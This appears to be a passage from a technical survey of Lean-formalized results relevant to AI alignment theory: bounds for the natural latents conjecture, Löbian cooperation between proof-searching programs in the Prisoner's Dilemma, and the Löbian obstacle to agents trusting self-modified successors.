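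Lorell did not publish a proof in ordinary language, which he described as unfit "for even impolite human company." Confidence in the result therefore depends on the Lean statement and the kernel. The best check of the statement came from a researcher who had written the conjecture in Lean, without AI, before Lorell's announcement. Lorell's files also prove this independent version, with a little extra code to connect the two sets of definitions. The same researcher ran the result through Comparator, so nobody has to rely on the AI's description of what it proved.

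That check turned out well, but later work on the problem shows how easily a checked proof can fall short of its description. When one contributor improved the constant to 698, a model reviewing the code confirmed the new theorem and its three standard axioms. The review also showed that the main theorem, which other files would import, still had the constant 1771.

A more serious slip occurred in a proof for any number of observables, most of which was done by GPT 5.6. With three or more observables, redundancy can mean either that each observable alone determines the latent (a strong natural latent) or that any group of all but one determines it (a weak one). With two observables, these are the same. The person running the project had read the formal statement and definitions and was satisfied with them, then realized that the theorem covered only weak latents, when the goal was strong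 ones. An updated version covers both and the cases in between, with a bound that depends on the number of observables.

### How large the constant is

People and models soon lowered $C$ from 1771. Fable reached 698, and further Lean proofs gave 517 and then 96. Alexis Olson combined the contributors' work into a single Lean proof that $C$ can be less than 7. Olson also proved in Lean a factor of 2 for observables with two values.

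The lower bound rose as well. Lorell's experiments kept producing 1.838, which he suspected was close to the true constant. Others found worse distributions that raised the bound to 1.948, then 1.96, and then above 2 with an example built on 30 points around a circle. A computer checked this example with exact fractions and interval arithmetic, which gives guaranteed bounds on rounding error, but the calculation is not in Lean. The true constant therefore lies between 2 and 7. Searches over two- and three-valued observables could not have found these distributions, because the worst cases have more values.

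Whether the theorem is useful for a particular distribution depends on the size of $C$. For the two noisy bits, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error below $1771 \times 0.275 \approx 487$ bits if $C = 1771$, and below $7 \times 0.275 \approx 1.93$ bits if $C = 7$, but the constant latent already achieves 0.5 bits. The theorem is useful when the observables share a lot of information and a stochastic latent captures nearly all of it, as with long strings whose shared half contains a few copying errors.

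### What the proof explains

Mathematicians have so far learned little from the proof about why the conjecture is true. Lorell had not gone through its internals carefully when he announced it, and called that both a drawback and a selling point of formalizing in Lean. When asked, he could not explain why such a simple statement had no simple proof. The conjecture might belong to a theory that nobody has worked out yet, or a slightly different conjecture might be more natural.

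He wants a smaller constant mainly because, if the best constant is about 2, a proof that reaches only 500 probably relies on steps that have little to do with why the theorem holds. Olson's rewritten proof comes with a human-readable plan, which should help. *The Plan*, the 2025 update on this line of research, argues that even with AI doing some of the work, human understanding will probably be the main bottleneck, partly because people have to tell real progress from slop. One contributor to the improved bounds doubted that this conjecture was particularly important compared with much else in the wider study of natural abstractions.

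Even so, the result means researchers can use the deterministic definition of natural latents without losing generality, up to a constant factor. Wentworth and Lorell had planned to switch to that definition in 2025, relying on the proof that failed.

### What is still open

The most precisely stated open problem is to find the smallest $C$. Proving the bound for any particular $C$ below 7, or finding a distribution that needs $C$ above 2.1, would be a well-defined task for a prover. A constructive proof would also be valuable, because the theorem shows that a good function $\Gamma$ exists but gives no practical way to find it.

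Some form of the capped version may still be true if it allows a little extra mediation error. Claude proposed another way to strengthen the theorem, which is to multiply the mediation error by a weight $w$ on both sides:

$$\min_\Gamma \left[w\,I(X;Y \mid \Gamma) + H(\Gamma \mid X) + H(\Gamma \mid Y)\right] \le C \inf_\Lambda \left[w\,I(X;Y \mid \Lambda) + I(Y;\Lambda \mid X) + I(X;\Lambda \mid Y)\right].$$

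The Lean theorem is the case $w = 1$. It immediately gives a constant for each of the other weights, but that constant gets worse as $w$ moves away from 1. The stronger claim would be that one constant works for every weight.

The Lean theorem does not settle a separate bounty that Wentworth and Lorell posted in May 2025. Many distributions have no natural latent but may still have redundant information, meaning variables that each observable approximately determines. The bounty asks whether there is always a largest such variable, one that contains all the others. Combining all these variables into one is not enough, because the errors add up. If an observable $X$ leaves 0.01 bits of uncertainty about each of a thousand variables, it can leave 10 bits about all of them together. The answer could also depend on how much error is allowed in the largest variable, so a Lean version would have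 to specify that amount.

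## Programs that cooperate by proving things about each other

The natural latents conjecture is about probabilities and entropies. In a program game the players themselves search for proofs, so a Lean theorem about them is a theorem about what a formal system can prove. The usual game is a Prisoner's Dilemma that two players play once, with these payoffs (the first player's, then the second's):

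| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player earns one more point by defecting, whatever the other player does, so ordinary players both defect and get 1 point each instead of the 2 they would get by both cooperating. Programs that can read each other's source code can do better. CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose source code is identical to its own, so two copies cooperate, but adding a comment to one copy's code makes both defect.

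*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot. It searches for a PA proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that when about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty were given a version of this case, around 95% guessed that both searches fail and both programs defect.

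### Löb's theorem

The operator $\Box$, which turns a sentence $\varphi$ into the sentence that PA proves $\varphi$, obeys three rules:

1. If PA proves $\varphi$, then PA proves $\Box\varphi$, because PA can check any actual proof.
2. PA proves $\Box(\varphi\to\psi)\to(\Box\varphi\to\Box\psi)$, because joining a proof of $\varphi\to\psi$ to a proof of $\varphi$ gives a proof of $\psi$.
3. PA proves $\Box\varphi\to\Box\Box\varphi$, which is rule 1 stated inside PA.

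By Löb's theorem, if PA proves $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$, then PA already proves $\varphi$. So there is no fourth rule that PA proves $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$ for every $\varphi$, even though what PA proves is true. This is also why an agent has trouble proving that its own reasoning is trustworthy.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. A standard construction, the diagonal lemma, supplies a sentence $\psi$ for which PA proves $\psi\leftrightarrow(\Box\psi\to\varphi)$. Roughly, $\psi$ means "if this sentence is provable, then $\varphi$". Now suppose PA proves $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$. Then PA proves each of these lines:

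1. $\psi\to(\Box\psi\to\varphi)$, by the construction of $\psi$.
2. $\Box\psi\to\Box(\Box\psi\to\varphi)$, by rules 1 and 2.
3. $\Box\psi\to(\Box\Box\psi\to\Box\varphi)$, by rule 2 again.
4. $\Box\psi\to\Box\varphi$, because rule 3 turns $\Box\psi$ into $\Box\Box\psi$.
5. $\Box\psi\to\varphi$, by the assumption that $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$.
6. $\psi$, because line 5 is exactly what $\psi$ is equivalent to.
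7. $\Box\psi$, by rule 1.
8. $\varphi$, from lines 5 and 7.

If $\varphi$ is the false sentence $0=1$, then $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$ is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent, and the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. For other sentences, the theorem can have welcome consequences. Critch and colleagues recall the logician Raymond Smullyan's story of a cure that works if and only if the patient believes in it, which by Löb's theorem is bound to work.

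### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let $A$ be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and $B$ the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". PA can read the two programs' code and verify that a proof of either sentence makes the other true:

$$\Box B\to A \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Box A\to B .$$

A proof of "$A$ and $B$" contains a proof of each half, so PA also proves

$$\Box(A\wedge B)\to(\Box A\wedge\Box B)\to(A\wedge B).$$

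This is the assumption of Löb's theorem with $\varphi = A\wedge B$, so PA proves $A\wedge B$. Each FairBot eventually finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove this.

Mutual defection looks just as self-consistent as mutual cooperation, but two copies of the program cooperate because it cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates and does not act on a proof of defection. If a program instead defects when it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, the same argument shows that two copies of it defect.

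No opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates. FairBot cooperates only after finding a PA proof that the opponent cooperates, and PA proves only true statements about what programs do. This argument takes place outside PA, because it relies on PA being sound, which PA cannot prove.

Löbian cooperation is also much less fragile than CliqueBot's. Two FairBots cooperate even if they use different programming languages or different ways of encoding proofs as numbers. Barasz and colleagues show that the two can even search for proofs in incompatible systems, one with the axiom that PA is consistent and the other with the axiom that it is not, because the cooperation proof only requires that both systems contain PA.

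### Modal agents

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so scores a point less than it would by defecting. PrudentBot fixes this with an extra check. It cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, meaning that their moves depend only on which statements are provable about how the opponent plays against them and against certain simpler modal agents. A short calculation gives the outcome for any two modal agents. At level 0, every sentence of the form $\Box\varphi$ counts as true. At each higher level, $\Box\varphi$ counts as true if $\varphi$ held at all lower levels. The agents' moves (cooperate or defect) eventually stop changing, and the final ones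 are what the programs actually play.

| Move | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

Level 0 represents the case where PA is inconsistent and therefore proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. Because PA cannot rule out this case, it cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA+1 can prove this because its extra axiom removes level 0. If PrudentBot used plain PA for both checks, it would defect against FairBot and against itself.

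Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that carries out such calculations. It cannot determine which modal agent is best. For any two that behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other, so neither does better against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues leave open whether any natural definition of "best" is compatible with this result, so finding the best modal agent is a definition-dependent problem.

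### Proofs of at most k symbols

FairBot as described may search forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) limits the search to proofs of at most $k$ symbols, so the program always stops. Later papers call this version DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". The reverse program is CupodBot, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". With $k = 10$, CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot because no proof that DefectBot defects fits in 10 symbols, but with $k$ at a billion it finds such a proof and defects.

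Write $\Box_k\varphi$ for "some proof of $\varphi$ has at most $k$ symbols". Let $p(k)$ be a statement about the number $k$, such as "DupocBot with budget $k$ cooperates with its copy". The bounded theorem supposes that the proof system proves

$$\Box_k\,p(k)\to p(k)\quad\text{for all sufficiently large } k .$$

The conclusion is that, for every $k$ above some possibly larger threshold, $p(k)$ has a proof of at most $k$ symbols. DupocBot meets the assumption because finding such a proof makes it cooperate. Two copies with a large enough budget therefore find the proof and cooperate.

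The argument follows the same lines as before, with a proof length attached to every box. For instance, joining a proof of $a$ symbols to one of $b$ symbols gives a proof of $a+b+c$ symbols, for a fixed $c$. One proof of fixed length covers all large $k$, and applying it to a particular $k$ adds only about $\log k$ symbols, so the result fits within $k$ symbols once $k$ is large enough.

Critch and colleagues make four assumptions about the proof system:

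- It can express every computable function, which it needs in order to describe programs.
- It can write the number $k$ in about $\log k$ symbols, as binary notation does. If it wrote $k$ as a row of $k$ strokes, merely naming DupocBot's budget would use up the whole budget.
- It allows abbreviations, so that a long expression needs to appear only once.
- It can verify a proof of $\ell$ symbols by means of another proof whose length is proportional to $\ell$.

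### The Lean library

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) replaced these assumptions with a specific proof system and proved the bounded theorem for it in Lean. An earlier workshop version, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, covered nine programs, with a theorem for the outcome of each of the 45 possible pairings (including each program against itself). People wrote those proofs by hand, and an automated pipeline that turns plain-language descriptions of strategies into checked theorems then proved 40 of the 45 again without help.

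The November 2026 paper covers twelve programs and decides 69 of their 78 pairings. Its proof system, S, is PA with an extra constant for each of the two moves, and proof length is measured in symbols. The earlier Lean version of Critch's theorem used a purpose-built calculus instead. The new library builds on *Foundation*, the Lean project that supplies PA proofs as objects.

The library has about 159,000 lines, most of which AI agents wrote over two months. It contains no `sorry` and uses only the three standard axioms. To check what the theorems mean, a reader needs to study ten definitions, including those of proof length, $\Box_k$ and how a program runs.

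About 96,000 of the lines prove that if S has a proof of $\varphi$ with $\ell$ symbols, then S can prove that it has one, with a proof whose length grows at most like $\ell^{16}$. Critch had assumed growth proportional to $\ell$. The weaker bound is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs whose length is some power of $\log k$, and the 16th power of such a length is still far below $k$ when $k$ is large.

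The formalization also exposed a mistake. Critch and colleagues had defined a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They set its match against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large enough budget, DIMCID defects against every program. An "if" statement is vacuously true when its first half is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects is nearly a proof of the statement it searches for. Löb's theorem applies because a proof that DIMCID defects would therefore lead it to defect.

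### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates, but could not prove it. Löb's theorem doesn't help, because neither outcome is self-fulfilling the way mutual cooperation between two DupocBots is. Duclaux and colleagues used a symmetry instead.

The two extra constants of S, $c_C$ and $c_D$, stand for cooperation and defection. An axiom states that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without fixing which. Swapping the constants throughout a proof in S keeps every step valid and the number of symbols the same. A statement therefore has a proof of at most $k$ symbols exactly when the statement with the constants swapped has one.

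Swapping the two moves throughout DupocBot's code, including in the statement it tries to prove, turns it into CupodBot, and the same swap turns CupodBot into DupocBot. Every proof search succeeds or fails as it did before, so every move flips. The two bots must therefore make opposite moves when they play each other, which means exactly one of them cooperates. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates at every budget.

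Critch and colleagues had considered a symmetry argument but saw that, although the programs are mirror images, the proof checker inside them might not treat the two moves alike. Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap by designing S to be symmetric, which required changing how S refers to programs. A program normally appears in arithmetic as a code number, which stays the same when the constants are swapped, so they named each program by an expression that contains the constants. The theorem is therefore specific to S. In a system that fixes cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, a statement and its mirror image might need proofs of different lengths, and the argument would not work unchanged.

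### Proving that a search failed

In all nine undecided pairings, the difficulty is that one program has to prove that another program's search fails. CupodTrollBot, for example, searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot this search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate in return if it can prove within $k$ symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates. But that requires proving that no proof of at most $k$ symbols identifies DupocBot as CupodBot, and going through all the candidates one by one would take far more than $k$ symbols.

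A shortcut cannot work in every case. One counterexample is a program that searches for a proof, at most $k$ symbols long, that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and S would have proved something false. The search therefore fails, and the program defects. The statement that it defects is true but has no proof of at most $k$ symbols, so any proof that the search fails must be longer than $k$ symbols.

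The question for the nine pairings is how short S's proofs of limited versions of its own consistency can be. Let $\mathrm{Con}(n)$ be the statement that no proof of at most $n$ symbols ends in a contradiction. S proves $\mathrm{Con}(n)$ for each particular $n$, since that is a finite check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least $n^{\epsilon}$ symbols, for some fixed $\epsilon>0$. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is an open problem whether about $n$ symbols are enough.

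A Lean proof shows that if DupocBot finds the proof it needs against CupodTrollBot, then S can prove $\mathrm{Con}(n)$ in about $n$ symbols, for $n$ just below $k$. Proving that no such short consistency proofs exist would settle all nine pairings for large budgets, and DupocBot, for example, would defect against CupodTrollBot. Proving that they do exist would not be enough by itself, because the Lean proof does not establish the converse.

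### How large a budget? MAIS-01

Levine's problem MAIS-01 asks how long a proof of $\varphi$ must be, given a proof of $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$ with $k$ symbols. Once someone has fixed `bound` as an explicit polynomial, an upper bound would look like this in Lean:

```lean
theorem lob_overhead (φ : Sentence) (k : ℕ)
    (h : ProvableWithin k (Implies (Box φ) φ)) :
    ProvableWithin (bound k φ.length) φ := by
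  sorry
```

In the eight-line proof of Löb's theorem, the overhead from most lines depends only on the length of $\varphi$. At line 7, however, the system has to verify its own proof of $\psi$, which contains the original $k$ symbols. The overhead therefore comes mainly from verifying a proof inside the system, and the 96,000 lines of Lean bound that part of the overhead for S. Current provers thus seem able to establish a polynomial upper bound for S. Finding the least possible overhead is much harder because it also requires showing that no shorter proof exists.

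Levine also asks for an explicit budget above which two copies of the bounded FairBot cooperate. The Lean library proves that such a budget exists but doesn't compute it, because at several points it uses Gödel's completeness theorem to show that a proof exists without constructing one. To compute the budget, a prover would have to replace those steps with actual proofs in S and count their symbols.

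It would also need an exponent smaller than 16. Even if the verified proofs had only $\log_2 k$ symbols, $(\log_2 k)^{16}$ would not drop below $k$ until $k$ was about $3\times10^{32}$. Levine suggests starting with an experiment that runs the bounded searches for two small programs in a weak proof system and records the smallest budget at which the programs cooperate.

### What is left of Critch, Dennis and Russell's list

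The 2022 paper listed ten open problems. Duclaux and colleagues settled two pairings and made progress on two other problems.

| Problem | Status | What a prover would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prove Löb's theorem without the sentence $\psi$ | Open | A definition of a proof that refers to itself |
| 2. When do DupocBots lead a population to reward provable cooperation? | Open | A model of how the population changes |
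| 3. DupocBot against CupodBot | Settled for S | Nothing further |
| 4. Run two DupocBots on a home computer | Open | Working code and a fast proof search |
| 5. CupodBot against CIMCIC | Reduced | Bounds on the length of consistency proofs |
| 6. DupocBot against DIMCID | Settled for S: both defect | Nothing further |
| 7. A provability logic that tracks proof lengths | Open | Rules with lengths, and a proof that they are correct |
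| 8. Compute the budget each match needs | Open | A solution to problem 7 |
| 9. A bounded PrudentBot | Built | A proof that it cooperates with itself |
| 10. A similar program for a game with three moves | Open | A full definition of the program |

CIMCIC, in problem 5, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's.

James Payor found a partial substitute for what problem 1 asks for. His lemma, presented in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, states that if PA proves $\Box(\Box x\to x)\to x$, then PA proves $x$. Since $x$ implies $\Box x\to x$, rules 1 and 2 give $\Box x\to\Box(\Box x\to x)$, and the assumption then gives $\Box x\to x$. Applying rule 1 to this gives $\Box(\Box x\to x)$, and the assumption then gives $x$. The proof takes about six lines, compared with about 18 for a cooperation proof that first derives Löb's theorem.

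The lemma starts from a different assumption, so it does not prove Löb's theorem, and it needs programs with a different design. Each must cooperate when it can prove "if it is provable that we all cooperate, then we all cooperate". If proof length is bounded, a program might prove that no short proof of cooperation exists. The "if" statement would then be vacuously true, and the program could cooperate with a defector. In the discussion below the post, Payor sketches a version in which the inner proof can be a few symbols longer than the outer one.

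Problem 9 is only half solved. The bounded PrudentBot in the Lean library is a well-defined program that no opponent can exploit, but whether it cooperates with itself or with DupocBot depends on the open question about consistency proofs. The original PrudentBot avoided this dependence by using PA+1 for its check against DefectBot. A natural repair is to give that check a much larger budget than the search for cooperation, enough to go through every proof of at most $k$ symbols. Two such programs would probably cooperate with each other. The library lets a program run searches with different budgets, so someone could now state this conjecture exactly and give it to a prover.

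## Agents that must trust their successors

An agent that rewrites its own code, or builds another agent to carry on its work, needs a proof about every decision its successor will make, whereas FairBot needs a proof about only one move by its opponent. The agent can't work out those decisions in advance if the successor is more capable, so its trust has to rest on general facts about how the successor decides. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls this requirement the Vingean principle. Vingean reflection is reasoning that meets it.

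A property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it, so that it repeats from one version to the next like a tile on a floor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff posed the tiling problem in 2013 for agents that act only on proofs. Such an agent would want a successor that follows the same rule, but Löb's theorem rules out the obvious way of approving one.

### The Löbian obstacle

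Suppose an alarm sounds whenever something goes badly wrong, and a program can calculate whether it sounds at any step. $\mathrm{Safe}(b)$ means that the alarm never sounds after action $b$. Agent A takes an action only if a theory $T$, which contains PA, proves that the action is safe. A is considering whether to build B, which follows the same rule with the same $T$. Here $\Box$ means provability in $T$.

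1. From B's code, $T$ proves that if B takes action $b$, then $\Box\mathrm{Safe}(b)$.
2. A needs a proof that if B takes action $b$, then $\mathrm{Safe}(b)$, for every $b$.
3. A can't predict B's choice, so to get from line 1 to line 2 it needs $\Box\mathrm{Safe}(b)\to\mathrm{Safe}(b)$ for every $b$.
4. One possible action, $d$, sets off the alarm at once. Line 3 includes the case $\Box\mathrm{Safe}(d)\to\mathrm{Safe}(d)$.
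5. If $T$ proves this, then by Löb's theorem $T$ proves $\mathrm{Safe}(d)$.
6. $T$ also proves that $\mathrm{Safe}(d)$ is false, by calculating what happens. $T$ is therefore inconsistent and proves everything.

A consistent $T$ cannot prove line 3, so A cannot approve B this way. This is the Löbian obstacle. Even though $T$ proves that $d$ is unsafe, it cannot prove that B won't find a proof that $d$ is safe, because that would amount to proving $T$ consistent.

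### A chain that runs out

A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is consistent. Let $T_1$ be PA, let $T_2$ be $T_1$ plus the axiom that $T_1$ is consistent, and let $T_3$ be $T_2$ plus the axiom that $T_2$ is consistent.

Consistency is enough for this kind of safety. If $T_2$ proved $\mathrm{Safe}(b)$ although the alarm would sound at step 500, it would be inconsistent, because it could also prove by calculation that the alarm sounds then. $T_3$ has an axiom that excludes this inconsistency, so it proves that every action $T_2$ proves safe is safe.

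| Agent | Acts on proofs in | Can approve |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | $T_3$ | A2, because $T_3$ proves $T_2$ consistent |
| A2 | $T_2$ | A1, because $T_2$ proves $T_1$ consistent |
| A1 | $T_1$ | No further agent that acts on PA proofs |

Starting from $T_{100}$ would allow 99 successors instead of two. But each successor would reason in a weaker theory than the agent that built it, which is a drawback in a plan for self-improvement.

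### An endless descent

Each theory in an infinite sequence can prove the next one consistent, even though Gödel's theorem prevents a consistent theory from proving its own consistency. Benja Fallenstein found such a sequence. One construction uses ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory. Let $U_0$ be PA, and let $U_{k+1}$ be PA plus the axiom that $U_k$ is consistent. Then let $T_n$ be PA plus the axiom that if the first ZF proof of a contradiction has code number $x > n$, then $U_{x-n}$ is consistent.

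$T_n$ can prove $T_{n+1}$ consistent by considering two cases:

- If ZF is consistent, so is $T_{n+1}$, because ZF proves that every $U_k$ is consistent and hence proves the extra axiom of $T_{n+1}$.
- If ZF has a first contradiction at $x$, then $x$ is larger than $n$, since PA can check the numbers up to $n$. The axiom of $T_n$ then makes $U_{x-n}$ consistent. $U_{x-n}$ can verify what $x$ is, and it has the consistency of $U_{x-n-1}$ as an axiom, so it proves the extra axiom of $T_{n+1}$.

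If ZF is consistent, all these theories are true and the sequence never ends. None is weaker than PA. But each successor still reasons in a weaker theory than its builder, and no agent can approve an exact copy of itself.

### Parametric polymorphism

Another of Fallenstein's constructions, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent keep the same theory. It adds to PA a symbol $\kappa$ for an unspecified natural number, with an axiom for each sentence $\varphi(\kappa)$:

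$$\kappa>0\;\wedge\;\Box\varphi(\kappa)\;\to\;\varphi(\kappa-1).$$

Here $\Box$ means provability in the extended theory, $T_\kappa$. In this theory, a statement can be inferred from its own provability, but only with $\kappa$ lowered by one, so Löb's theorem does not apply. The axioms are true when $\kappa=0$, because their condition fails. If they are true when $\kappa=n$, then so are all the theorems, which makes the axioms true when $\kappa=n+1$. By induction, $T_\kappa$ is true for every $\kappa$.

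An agent now acts when it can prove that the alarm will stay silent for the next $\kappa$ steps. One step later, its successor will need to prove the same for the $\kappa$ steps that follow. The agent can rely on $\kappa-1$ of those steps, and its own current step brings the total to $\kappa$. It can therefore approve an exact copy of itself, which can approve another, and so on indefinitely.

The drawback is that $T_\kappa$ cannot prove even $\kappa>0$, since its axioms also hold for $\kappa=0$. Because the theorem holds for every $\kappa$, an outside observer can conclude that the alarm will never sound, but the agent itself cannot.

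### The procrastination paradox

Suppose one of the agents must press a button, but it doesn't matter when. Each agent prefers to leave this to its successor if it can prove that the button will still get pressed. If each agent could rely fully on its successor's proofs, the first would know that the second will act only on a proof that someone eventually presses the button. The first would conclude that someone will, and wait. The second would reason the same way about the third, and so on, so nobody would ever press the button even though every agent had a proof that someone would.

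Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied a logical model in which an agent treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. Naive designs either reasoned incorrectly and could put off an important task forever, or could not justify even obviously safe rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the problem extends beyond their model and offer only partial solutions.

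The paradox shows why the constructions above work better for guaranteeing that an alarm never sounds than for guaranteeing that a button is eventually pressed. If the alarm does sound, a finite calculation reveals it, so a consistent theory cannot falsely prove that the alarm never sounds. No finite amount of waiting refutes "someone will eventually press the button", so a consistent theory can prove that claim even when it is false. The theories in a computable sequence cannot all be true and also prove that one another's claims of this kind are true, because every agent would then wait and the theories would have proved something false.

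An agent that uses parametric polymorphism doesn't procrastinate, but it also can't delegate. To leave the button to a successor, it would have to prove that the successor will press it within $\kappa$ steps, which requires proving that $\kappa>0$. It can't prove that, so it presses the button itself. For the same reason, it could not justify starting a job that takes ten steps.

Another fix is to require that sufficiently late actions make almost no difference to utility. Pressing the button very late is then worth about as little as never pressing it, so delaying forever loses utility. But this requirement rules out valuing a civilization that lasts forever much more than one that lasts for any finite time. Replacing proofs with probabilities does not automatically solve the problem either. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) points to a companion report by Fallenstein on procrastination in a probabilistic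 logic.

### Proving that a proof will exist

*Working through a small tiling result* (James Payor, 2025) makes a smaller change. A program receives two questions, whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts program Y as its successor. It should take the chocolate, and so should every program in any chain of successors it starts.

The natural rule is to accept Y if $T$ proves that every chain starting from Y keeps taking the chocolate. A program with this rule cannot accept itself, because of the Löbian obstacle. Payor instead calls a program good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good:

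$$\mathrm{good}(X)\leftrightarrow \mathrm{Chocolate}(X)\wedge\forall Y\,\big(X \text{ accepts } Y\to\Box\,\mathrm{good}(Y)\big).$$

The definition refers to itself only inside $\Box$, so the diagonal lemma gives a sentence that satisfies it. Suppose the program accepts Y exactly when $\Box\,\mathrm{good}(Y)$. The claim that the program is good then reduces to $\Box\,\mathrm{good}(Y)\to\Box\,\mathrm{good}(Y)$, which is trivial, so the program accepts itself. It also accepts the original program and every successor that the original accepted.

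It still rejects a program that searches for a proof that a proof of goodness exists. Accepting that program would require $\Box\Box\,\mathrm{good}(Y)\to\Box\,\mathrm{good}(Y)$. If Y refuses chocolate, $\mathrm{good}(Y)$ is false, and $T$ would then prove its own inconsistency by Löb's theorem. Payor considers allowing any finite number of nested proofs, which would admit this program, but the same argument would exclude one that searches for a proof that some finite number is enough. To conclude that the programs actually keep taking chocolate, one must still assume, from outside $T$, that its proofs are correct.

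### Agents that maximize expected utility

An agent that compares expected utilities doesn't need a proof before it acts. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent that used its future utility function instead could score well by adopting an easier goal.

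Demski and colleagues proved tiling results for updateless decision theory (UDT), which chooses the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads it asks you for \$10, and on tails it pays you \$100 if you would have paid on heads. Paying after heads only loses money, but a commitment made before the flip to pay on heads has an expected value of $0.5\times100-0.5\times10=45$ dollars, so a UDT agent pays. An agent that would refuse has a reason to rewrite itself before the flip, so its decision procedure does not tile.

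UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once. If utility depends only on outward behavior, a policy that includes self-modification cannot do better than one that produces the same behavior without it. This proves tiling, but the proof hardly involves trust, because a single calculation determines every decision.

UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, suppose an agent presses a red or green button, forgets its choice and then presses again. It gets \$10 if both presses are green and \$5 if both are red. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too. One theorem establishes tiling by assuming that such failures don't happen. A more interesting one assumes that the agent knows it will follow UDT 1.0, but not what it will do. The agent expects to gain nothing by forcing a later choice, because it expects to make the best choice anyway.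 The theorem covers only self-modifications that fix a single later choice. It also requires the agent to know how good its later choice will be, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing the value of your next chess move before finding the move.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a preliminary follow-up, allows the agent to misjudge that value by up to $\varepsilon$. Self-modification then looks better by at most $\varepsilon$, and under further conditions the average error tends to zero as the agent learns. One condition is that an action is not evidence about the agent's other choices. Suppose action X is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on a later choice, and Y is worth 0.8 or 0.1, so X is better whichever later choice the agent makes. If taking X is a sign that the later choice will be the bad one, and taking Y is a sign that it will be the good one, the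 agent values X at 0.2 and Y at 0.8. Even when the conditions hold, the agent can occasionally make large errors while the average tends to zero, and one large error is enough for it to modify itself permanently.

### What a prover could start on

The Löbian obstacle takes one line once Löb's theorem is available:

```lean
theorem lobian_obstacle
    (h : ∀ b, Provable T (Implies (Box (Safe b)) (Safe b))) :
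    ∀ b, Provable T (Safe b) :=
  fun b => loeb (h b)
```

The other results vary in how much they need.

| Result or question | Status | What a Lean version needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of three theories | Paper theorem | Provability in PA and its extensions |
| Endless descent | Paper theorem | The same, plus ZF proofs as objects |
| Parametric polymorphism | Paper theorem | A theory whose axioms mention its own proofs |
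| Payor's self-accepting program | Paper theorem | The diagonal lemma and the rules for $\Box$ |
| UDT 1.1, and UDT 1.0 with coordination assumed | Paper theorems | Policies, self-modifications and expected utility |
| UDT 1.0 reasoning about its own choices | Definition-dependent | Probabilities that are uncertain about calculations |
| The largest search budget an agent can approve | Exact open problem | Bounds on the length of consistency proofs |
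| When one reasoner should trust another | Definition-dependent | A definition of trust |

*Foundation*, the Lean library for logic, already has PA proofs and the second incompleteness theorem, which cover much of the background for the first four rows. The closest machine-checked work on tiling is *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), in which Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar used the proof assistant HOL4 to implement the principle "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$" for HOL4's own logic. They avoided Löb's theorem by assuming a large cardinal, a strong axiom of set theory, much as $T_3$ needs an axiom that $T_2$ lacks. With an infinite hierarchy of such assumptions, they extended the method to systems that replace themselves.

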